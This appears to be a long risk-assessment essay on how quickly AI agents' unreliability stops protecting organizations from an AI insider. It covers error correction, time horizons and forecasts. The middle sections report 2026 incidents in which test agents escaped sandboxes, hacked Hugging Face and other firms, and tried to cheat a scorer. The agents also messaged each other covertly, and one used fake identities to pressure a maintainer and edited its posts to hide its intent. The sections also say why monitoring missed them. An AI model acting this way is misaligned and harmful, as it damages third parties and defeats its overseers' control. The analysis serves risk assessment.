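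The system also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong often produces such answers. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. Earlier, the researchers had run the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found none that it got wrong both times.

One step in the full run still took 18 votes. In published samples, the copies that got it wrong mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer won in the end, but copies can repeat the same mistake even in a puzzle this simple.

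The result refutes the claim that small errors must defeat any long job done by language models, but it is much weaker evidence about an insider's scheme. The researchers supplied the strategy and fixed the steps in advance, so the system only had to carry out instructions, and a short computer program could have done the same. They also began testing a version that divides problems up itself, but only on multiplication. The method could suit payroll entries, but not a conversation with a suspicious supervisor, where there is no answer key and the agent can't take back what it has said.

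### What copies and checks cannot fix

Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. In the simplified payroll fraud, the agent had a 30% chance of answering the supervisor convincingly. If three copies voted and all the wrong copies gave the same answer, that chance would fall to 22%. Checking can therefore make a strong skill nearly perfect without improving the weak skill that limits the agent.

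Shared errors limit voting even on easy steps. Suppose each copy gets 1% of steps wrong, and a tenth of those errors are shared, so that every copy makes the same mistake on one step in a thousand. With three votes per step, a 1,000-step job then has a 29% chance of success, compared with 74% if all errors were independent. More votes cannot raise that chance above 37%.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In one comparison, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. An assessor can test for this with a measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026),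 which is how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the pairs of answers where at least one is wrong. Having an agent check its own work may not help much either. The research that Chen and colleagues surveyed suggests that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence, such as a test result or a bank balance.

Many jobs are also hard to divide into small pieces. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that their method's cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece, because copies rarely produce identical long answers. Someone also has to know the steps beforehand, but an insider often learns what to do next only from how colleagues react.

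Handing a job from one agent to the next may even reduce the chance of finishing it. If Ord is right that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, each fresh agent starts at the riskiest stage. On the Weibull curve used earlier, one agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 20% chance of finishing a 160-hour job alone, while ten such agents doing 16 hours each have only a 2% chance of all succeeding. But if each part has a reliable check and the agents can quietly repeat a failed part up to four times, the chance rises to 96%, assuming independent tries. Having a reliable check therefore matters far more than the added risk of starting afresh.

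That penalty may not exist. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* used METR's repeated runs to test whether the average hazard falls within a task. For five leading models in the first data release, the results are evidence against a falling hazard, but only under assumptions the data can't verify. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. If the hazard rises during a job, replacing an agent partway could improve the chance of finishing even without checks, provided the new agent receives good notes.

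## Comparing the estimate with incidents and full-length exercises

The estimate extrapolates from short tasks to longer jobs. Long exercises and real incidents test the assumptions behind that extrapolation together. The earlier steps imply that a leading agent will finish a 20-hour technical job in a little under half of its attempts, do worse when it has to judge people, and benefit greatly from retries and from running copies of itself. Recorded events provide evidence on all three predictions, but nearly all of these events involve breaking into computer systems, and none involves a payroll office.

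### A 20-hour attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has an exercise in which an agent attacks a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in six of ten in May.

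METR's horizons for Mythos Preview predict roughly this result. The constant-hazard, Weibull and logistic curves all give the model a 42% to 44% chance of completing a 20-hour job. They hardly differ because 20 hours is close to the model's 50% horizon.

Ten attempts are a weak test, though. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally able, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five, so the results don't prove that it was better. Agents' successes also cluster in particular tasks, so ten attempts at one exercise are little evidence of how agents would do on other 20-hour jobs.

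By LeCun's formula, a small improvement could account for the difference. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent would need a 96.3% chance of success on each step to have a 30% chance of finishing, and 98.4% to have a 60% chance. Cutting the error rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would double the number of completed attacks.

The agents did better here than the figures from OpenAI's research work would suggest. The October line through those figures gives an agent about a 20% chance of finishing a 20-hour job, which would put its chance of finishing at least six out of ten attempts below 1%. OpenAI's agents were different, and its estimates of human time may assume people who know the work better. The kind of job probably matters too, because an agent attacking a network usually finds out at once whether a step has worked. METR's curves therefore seem usable for technical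 jobs that an agent can check as it goes, but the lower figures from real work are a better starting point for jobs that depend on how other people react.

An insider also has to finish without anyone stopping it, so an organization that builds its own exercise should record every alert the agent sets off, as well as whether it finishes.

### What agents have done to real organizations

Human attackers were behind the first widely reported case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and some of the attempts succeeded. Claude had no inside access to the targets. It did 80% to 90% of the work independently, according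 to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025).

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as stolen secrets. The attackers had to check what it told them, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

In 2026, agents attacked real organizations without anyone asking them to. The table summarizes three sets of incidents, all from tests of hacking ability, as described by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

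| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the agents had | A closed test environment and an internal service supplying software packages | A test environment that should have been closed but had a path to the internet | A test environment with deliberate internet access |
| Extent | About 1,200 agents in contact, some 700 attacking, 8–13 July | Six runs out of 141,006 reviewed, and a later discovery from January | 10 runs out of 122, with 19 unsanctioned actions, 25–28 July |
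| Furthest result | Administrator-level access and four private code repositories copied | Unauthorized access to the live systems of three organizations, then a fourth case | The most serious attempts failed |
| How it came to light | Hugging Face caught the intrusion | Anthropic searched old transcripts | AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic |

In all three incidents, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of how often agents at work will do it. OpenAI later found that its ordinary product setup can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same tests.

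The agents in the Hugging Face attack resembled insiders more than the others did. They had legitimate access to an internal OpenAI service, misused it to reach the internet, and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Once they could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access across several groups of machines. On 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut them out, agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

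Several agents shared this work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that one agent discovered working Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, a way to read the company's files. A second agent confirmed the discovery and shared it with the others. A third got its own commands to run on the company's servers and became one of the coordinators.

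This shows how running many copies can make up for unreliability. If only one agent in a thousand would manage a step, there is about an even chance that at least one of 700 independent agents will. These agents weren't independent, but they shared what they learned, so each discovery had to happen only once. An estimate based on the chance that one agent finishes a job alone would have badly understated the danger.

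The number of actions is a poor guide to how long the job would take a person. The blogger Dubach added up the daily totals in Hugging Face's account and got 17,613 actions. At a minute each, they would take a person almost 300 hours, but hundreds of agents duplicated one another's work, and a skilled person would have skipped most of it. Without a better estimate of how long a person would need, the attack can't be placed on METR's chart.

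Anthropic's models did far less in the cases it found. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. According to the news site BTW Media, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same company's credentials and live data, a run of Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and an internal model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one application. That model later stopped. Anthropic says the attacks exploited basic weaknesses, so the agents succeeded partly because the organizations were poorly defended.

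Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This figure combines how often an agent found a way out of the test environment, how often it then attacked a real system, and how often that attack worked, so it shouldn't be read as a success rate. Most of the other runs may never have left the test environment.

### Mistakes agents could test and mistakes they couldn't

People had to check Claude's claims in the GTG-1002 campaign, but in the Hugging Face attack, agents did much of the checking themselves. They tested credentials before sharing them and repeated one another's experiments. When one agent worked out how to calculate the answers to the test problems, another obtained a real answer from its own problem and confirmed that the calculated answer matched it. If an agent had invented a password, the next agent to use it would have found out.

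The same agents spent days acting on a false belief that none of them could test. They thought the program scoring their work would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents had worked out the answers within hours and could have submitted them for a perfect score. Instead, they looked for ways to get past the supposed check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that check.

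This is another example of shared errors. Copies of the same model read the same published paper and drew the same wrong conclusion from it, and adding more copies gave them no reason to doubt it. A payroll fraud depends heavily on beliefs that are just as hard to test, such as whether the supervisor has become suspicious.

The agents made other damaging mistakes. Several crashed their own runs while experimenting. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one concluded that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Wijk and colleagues never saw the group achieve its main goal, a general way to fool the scorer, and they can't tell how much of the coordination helped. The agents were not entirely responsible for this failure, though, because all eleven main coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July, most likely when some outside process ended their runs.

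The investigation provided more evidence of uneven skills. The investigators had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol could help break into a well-defended company but was unreliable at describing how the break-in happened. Some of what we know about the attack also depends on its analysis.

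AISI's tests came closer to measuring the skill that matters most in a long fraud, handling a suspicious person. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

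The maintainer refused. This was one failure against someone who was reviewing code and had reason to be careful, so it can't replace the 30% assumed for answering the supervisor in the simplified payroll example. The incident does show that an agent will attempt this kind of deception and adapt when somebody objects. AISI also warns that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

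### How long it took people to notice

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion two days after it reached the company's live systems. The company then reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI took longer, even though the agents were its own. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they shouldn't. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced it to the hacking tests but let the tests continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut the service down and erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and new agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

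When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alarm. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

These events are rare evidence about d in the retry formula, the chance that an agent loses its access after a failed or clumsy attempt. Staff noticed something wrong on three occasions before the attack, but only one of these interrupted the agents, and only for about two days. Even crashing a server hardly slowed the agents down. Three occasions are too few to estimate d, but they fit the earlier suspicion that people treat an agent's misconduct as a technical fault.

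Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for longer. The company began searching its old test runs only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It used AI agents for the search, and Anthropic (2026) later reported that the search had missed a batch of transcripts. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organization's system. Anthropic came across the batch in August while collecting material for METR, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

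The January break-in therefore remained undiscovered for about seven months, a long time even by the standards of some human insiders. This was because nobody had looked and nothing the agent did had drawn attention, rather than because of the agent's skill. The result for an organization is much the same, since an agent that can't maintain a cover story may still go undetected if no one reads its logs.

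AISI was the quickest. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped all the tests within an hour. By then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for three days. AISI admits its monitoring was not designed to watch the agents as they worked.

### When agents can't do the job they were given

In two of these incidents, the agents caused harm partly because they could not complete a task. This counts against the sceptics' view that an agent's weaknesses make it safer.

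For each problem in OpenAI's test, agents had to break into software through one specified flaw. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join these discussions the longer they worked on a problem.

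AISI similarly found that mistakes in the instructions led some agents to wrongly believe that no legitimate solution existed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

A clerk who gets an impossible assignment will usually complain or quietly give up, but a persistent agent may look for another way to produce the result, and it may be much better at breaking rules than at the work itself. A low success rate on ordinary work is therefore not reassuring if the agent spends the remaining time looking for ways around security controls. The assessor should find out what an agent does when it gets stuck, for example by including a few impossible tasks in the organization's own tests.

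### What developers had said about their agents' limits

In its 2025 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic rated the risk as very low, partly because of the model's limited ability. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and moderately confident that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection. Anthropic didn't consider these two points enough by themselves, and it also examined particular routes to harm one at a time.

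None of the 2026 incidents involved Opus 4, so they can't refute what Anthropic said about it, but they do show how quickly such a statement goes out of date. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, and by January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organization. In November 2025, Anthropic published its view that invented results were an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and that view lasted about eight months. The Hugging Face agents still made things up and misread their situation, but they didn't need people to sort the true claims from the false ones.

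The words "reliably" and "while avoiding detection" also limit what Anthropic's argument covers. The July agents were unreliable and people detected them, so even they might have passed by that standard, yet they took control of another company's systems. The argument is therefore of little use for assessing harm that requires only one success or that many agents attempt together.

METR found earlier that agents at the leading companies could plausibly start working on their own without anyone knowing. This finding has held up better, because the Hugging Face agents did almost exactly that for several days.

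Developers have since become somewhat more cautious. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document that reports the model's tests and risks) and "low" in the card for the next version, Opus 5.5. The change is in the right direction, but neither label is tied to a number, so no incident could show that either was wrong. A developer could make its reasoning testable by naming a job the agent can't do, the success rate it expects, and the result that would change its mind. AISI's 32-step exercise would have worked well for this.

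Based on its own incident, OpenAI advises organizations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are limited by the attention of individual attackers. This goes further than the evidence in one respect, because the agents' shared false belief limited them a great deal. But OpenAI is right about attention, since hundreds of agents worked in parallel through the night, and one handed its notes to a successor that had more of its computing budget left.

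### How much each side can claim

The strongest evidence for sceptics is that none of these incidents resembles an ordinary long-running fraud, in which a single agent keeps a concealed scheme going for months. The July attack on Hugging Face was over in days, whereas the human fraudsters in the 2012 cases often stayed hidden for years. The agents in the July attack left more than 70,000 messages and files on a company server. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records, but the ones they found were small and obvious trials meant to deceive an automatic scorer.

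However, these agents had little opportunity to do anything longer. OpenAI's and AISI's runs lasted days, and the agents were trying to finish a test, so they had no reason to stay hidden for a year. The incidents also have the same bias as the criminal cases, because we know only about agents that someone caught. Anthropic's fourth case suggests that a company can miss some agents even when it is looking for them.

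The events are stronger evidence against the claim that agents must be reliable before they can do serious harm. OpenAI's agents failed at their assigned task, misunderstood how it was scored, and got in one another's way, but they still obtained another company's private code. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of circumstances, including impossible tasks and an accidental means of communication. Both may be right, since an organization that runs thousands of agents will encounter rare combinations more often than one that employs a few dozen people.

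The incidents give little reason to change the 13% estimate for the payroll fraud, because no agent tried anything that depended on giving the same person consistent explanations for years. The estimate for technical sabotage needs more revision. For that estimate, the assessor should count all the agents that could share a file, cache or folder as one potential insider, even if each has separate work and nobody designed them to cooperate. Deleting the agents' messages is not enough to separate them again. OpenAI deleted the messages on 6 July, but on 19 July agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

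## Projecting when the limit would disappear

An organization that relies on an agent's weakness needs to know how long the weakness will last. If the agent's time horizon doubles at a steady rate, a date follows from simple arithmetic. Let T be the human time of the job, h the best agent's horizon at the chosen success rate, and D the doubling time. Then

doublings needed = log₂(T / h)

and the limit disappears after that number of doublings, each lasting D.

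### Choosing the inputs

A 160-hour job, about a month of full-time work, is a demanding target because it is longer than the 35 to 95 hours estimated for the payroll fraud. An agent that can finish it has more than met the human standard.

The success rate is harder to choose. A rate of 50% is closest to that of METR's paid professionals, but employees are probably more reliable in their own jobs, so 80% is a reasonable stricter standard. A 95% standard suits a scheme that a single failure would expose.

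The projection for METR's tasks starts from Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, which had horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and about four hours at 80%. Its logistic curve gives 51 minutes at 95%. The projection for real work starts from OpenAI's agents in October 2026. The line through their results gives 2.4 hours at 50% and under two minutes at 95%. Naam's estimate at 80% is 16 minutes. The table uses two doubling times: the four months that people now usually quote and the seven months that Kwa and colleagues first measured.

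| Starting point | Success rate | Doublings to 160 hours | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 16 hours | 50% | 3.3 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 4 hours | 80% | 5.3 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| METR's tasks, 51 minutes | 95% | 7.6 | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |
| OpenAI's work, 2.4 hours | 50% | 6.1 | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| OpenAI's work, 16 minutes | 80% | 9.2 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
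| OpenAI's work, under 2 minutes | 95% | 12.5 | Late 2030 | Early 2034 |

In the second row, for example, 160 divided by 4 is 40, and log₂ 40 is 5.3. At four months each, 5.3 doublings take 21 months, which run from May 2026 to February 2028. Small changes in the inputs hardly change the date. With a starting horizon of 3.1 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would be January 2028.

The doubling time matters more when the starting horizon is short. With a starting horizon of 16 minutes, adding a month to the doubling time delays the date by nine months, while halving the starting horizon delays it by only one doubling time. The 95% rows are the least reliable because neither METR nor OpenAI has measured success at that level on enough tasks.

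The second-hand figure of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra already allows a rough check on the first row. It is 1.3 doublings above Mythos Preview's 16 hours, which works out at three months per doubling counting to Astra's release in September, or about five counting to METR's November update. The 40-hour and 16-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so the agreement with a four-month doubling time may be luck.

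Human time also means different things in the upper and lower halves of the table. If OpenAI's estimates are for an experienced researcher, a job that takes such a person 160 hours would take a newcomer 800 to 2,880 hours, using the factor of 5 to 18 from METR's own code. At four months per doubling, the 80% date on METR's tasks would then move from early 2028 to between late 2028 and mid-2029, much closer to the late 2029 date from OpenAI's figures.

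The real-work figures are the better match for the payroll fraud, which would take the accountant about 40 hours. At four months per doubling, an agent would have a 50% chance of finishing it by early 2028 and an 80% chance by early 2029.

### What METR found at Anthropic

All these dates assume that growth stays steady. The main evidence that it is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It examined training data, computing power, test results for unreleased models and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

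METR found the 1.9-fold speed-up by comparing progress since October 2025 with earlier progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3-fold or 3-fold. The result surprised some well-informed people. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year.

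METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so on METR's estimate AI alone would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

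Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking most of the reasoning behind the 80%, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

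The public evidence on the cause is weaker. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight, because respondents had put little effort into them and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

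If growth in time horizons sped up by a factor of 1.9, as growth in Anthropic's index did, the doubling time would shrink from four months to about two. The 80% date would then be spring 2027 on METR's tasks and mid-2028 on real work. But the four-month figure already includes some models from after October 2025, so dividing it by 1.9 counts part of the acceleration twice.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. For an assessor, 1.4 is the more relevant number, because an organization can buy its agent from any developer. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and such gains don't improve the best available agent. METR adds that Anthropic's progress before October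 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later progress look faster by comparison.

OpenAI's models improved more steadily. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that they have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's version of the index since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the best models since late 2024. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the two rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months, which support the table's four-month doubling time better than a two-month one.

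### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts earlier several times this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

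A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is nine doublings above Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach that horizon in spring 2029, or earlier if growth speeds up. By August, the group had become less confident in this forecasting method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to their milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and they assume this gain doubles at a regular interval until it reaches the level the milestone requires.

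METR's report then changed the forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

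The forecast's standard is far above a competent insider's, since few accountants could do the work of a leading AI researcher. If the forecast is right, agents will probably reach the insider standard on technical jobs before the end of 2027. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent can keep a suspicious supervisor satisfied, because a company could automate most of its research without that skill.

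The group's record suggests some delay. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their original scenario. By July 2026, a preliminary analysis put it at 75%. But both figures predate METR's findings, and the November forecast puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the same scenario.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

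Ord attributes much of the recent improvement to inference scaling, which means letting a model use more computing power on each task. If he is right, growth should slow when the extra computing power becomes too expensive. Reinforcement learning also gets more expensive to scale as its share of the training budget grows. If it takes up 1% of the budget, a developer can make it ten times larger and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half the budget, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

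Running costs will probably limit honest work more than insider harm. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon" to find the point at which an agent becomes more expensive than a person, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. An employer would stop using an agent beyond that point, but an AI insider spends its employer's money. Where researchers each use thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day, an extra hundred dollars would be easy to miss. A spending cap for each agent would restore some of this limit.

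A second argument is that developers temporarily increased training compute faster than they can sustain. In May, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this could explain the leap to Claude Mythos, though he warned that Mythos was a single data point. *Over eight months of progress in two* makes a related argument. Its rough guess at Mythos's training compute is close to the industry-wide trend but may be well above Anthropic's own trend. If so, progress would slow again once Anthropic's spending on training returned to its usual growth rate.

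METR's report weakens this argument. Anthropic trained three more models between July and October, and METR found that progress stayed fast and that training compute did not explain it. A one-off increase in compute could still have started the acceleration, since METR thinks AI was less important in late 2025.

Shortages of chips, electricity or money could still slow progress later. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, before counting AI's own contribution. METR saw no significant bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months. But it changed its view several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

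If the doubling time for horizons rose from four months to seven at the start of 2028, the 80% date on METR's tasks would move by only about a month, to March 2028, because the horizon would already be near 160 hours when the slowdown began. On real work, the date would move from late 2029 to spring 2031.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs can explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because developers also spend money on staff, data and experiments. The cause hardly affects the forecast for the next year, when spending will probably keep growing. The cause matters more after that, because AI that speeds up its own development could make growth even faster, while growth that depends on spending will slow when investors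 stop increasing their funding.

The slowest forecast is based on real work. A line fitted to OpenAI's results puts the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October. At that rate, the horizon would double every year and a half and reach 160 hours around 2040. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

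On the same line, the 50% horizon doubled every five months and would reach 160 hours in spring 2029. It is the better basis for a forecast because it is much closer to the tasks OpenAI measured. Naam's case about the current level is stronger than his case about the rate, and he accepts that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings.

The 2040 date would still be plausible for mixed work in which many tasks need a skill that agents don't acquire. But long before then, an AI insider could reach 80% on a scheme that avoids the missing skill.

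### Different dates for different jobs

A single projected date for all insider jobs would be misleading. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but very different starting levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, a kind of job on which an agent's horizon is 100 times shorter than on another would lag by about 27 months.

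OpenAI's success rates suggest a gap almost as large within one company. If its monitoring tasks (79% success) and its tasks on code for running finished models (25%) were equally long, the gap would be 5.3 doublings on the October line, or 21 months. Monitoring tasks are probably shorter, so the real gap may be smaller.

Progress has also sped up more in some kinds of work than in others. For each of four measures of ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several growth curves to earlier results and tested how well they predicted later ones. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seems to have begun when developers introduced reasoning models in 2024. Those models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as models that don't reason.

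Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on those conditions. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

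If judgment improves more slowly than coding, the gap between them will widen. For example, if an agent's coding horizon doubles every two months and its horizon on tasks that need judgment doubles every seven months, after a year the first will have grown 64-fold and the second a little over threefold. METR's November results suggest the same pattern. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

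The limit has already disappeared for falsifying a credit report. The METR rows are the best guide to when it will disappear for technical sabotage that an agent can test as it works, and the possible doubling of pace at Anthropic is a good reason to plan for 2027. The payroll fraud depends more on how people react, so the real-work rows suit it better. The limit will probably disappear last for espionage over several years, unless the agent can copy everything instead of relying on judgment.

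### How the limit could go unnoticed

Forecasts can look outdated within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, published the following month, already made that forecast look too low. If the second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the horizon reached 40 hours before the end of the year.

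A new suite of tasks helps only until agents can complete most of it. METR's earlier suite could barely have distinguished a horizon of 30 hours from one of 100, and the longer tasks needed to do so take more time to build and to try out on people. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

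Outsiders also do not test the best models. METR's chart covers only public models, and the August copy had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. At Anthropic, the acceleration became much clearer once METR included unreleased models. An earlier estimate of 1.7 left out the newest of them. An organization that buys public models has a few months' warning, but the developer's own staff already work with the stronger agents.

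Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can miss when the limit disappears too. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Its August risk report concluded that its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which nobody outside the company could have known in July.

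OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on a suite of tasks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower value is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads OpenAI's figures as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement error, and OpenAI admits it tested on little text.

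Even accurate perplexity figures would be a poor warning for an organization that uses agents. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far longer tasks. The gains came mostly from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure.

### When to stop relying on the limit

Because the dates are uncertain, an assessor should decide in advance which measurements would mean that the organization must stop relying on an agent's weakness. The thresholds below are for the payroll fraud example, and other jobs would need their own.

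| Reading | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless version of the scheme, in the best available harness | 5 successes in 20 attempts | The true rate could be as high as 49%, close to that of METR's paid professionals |
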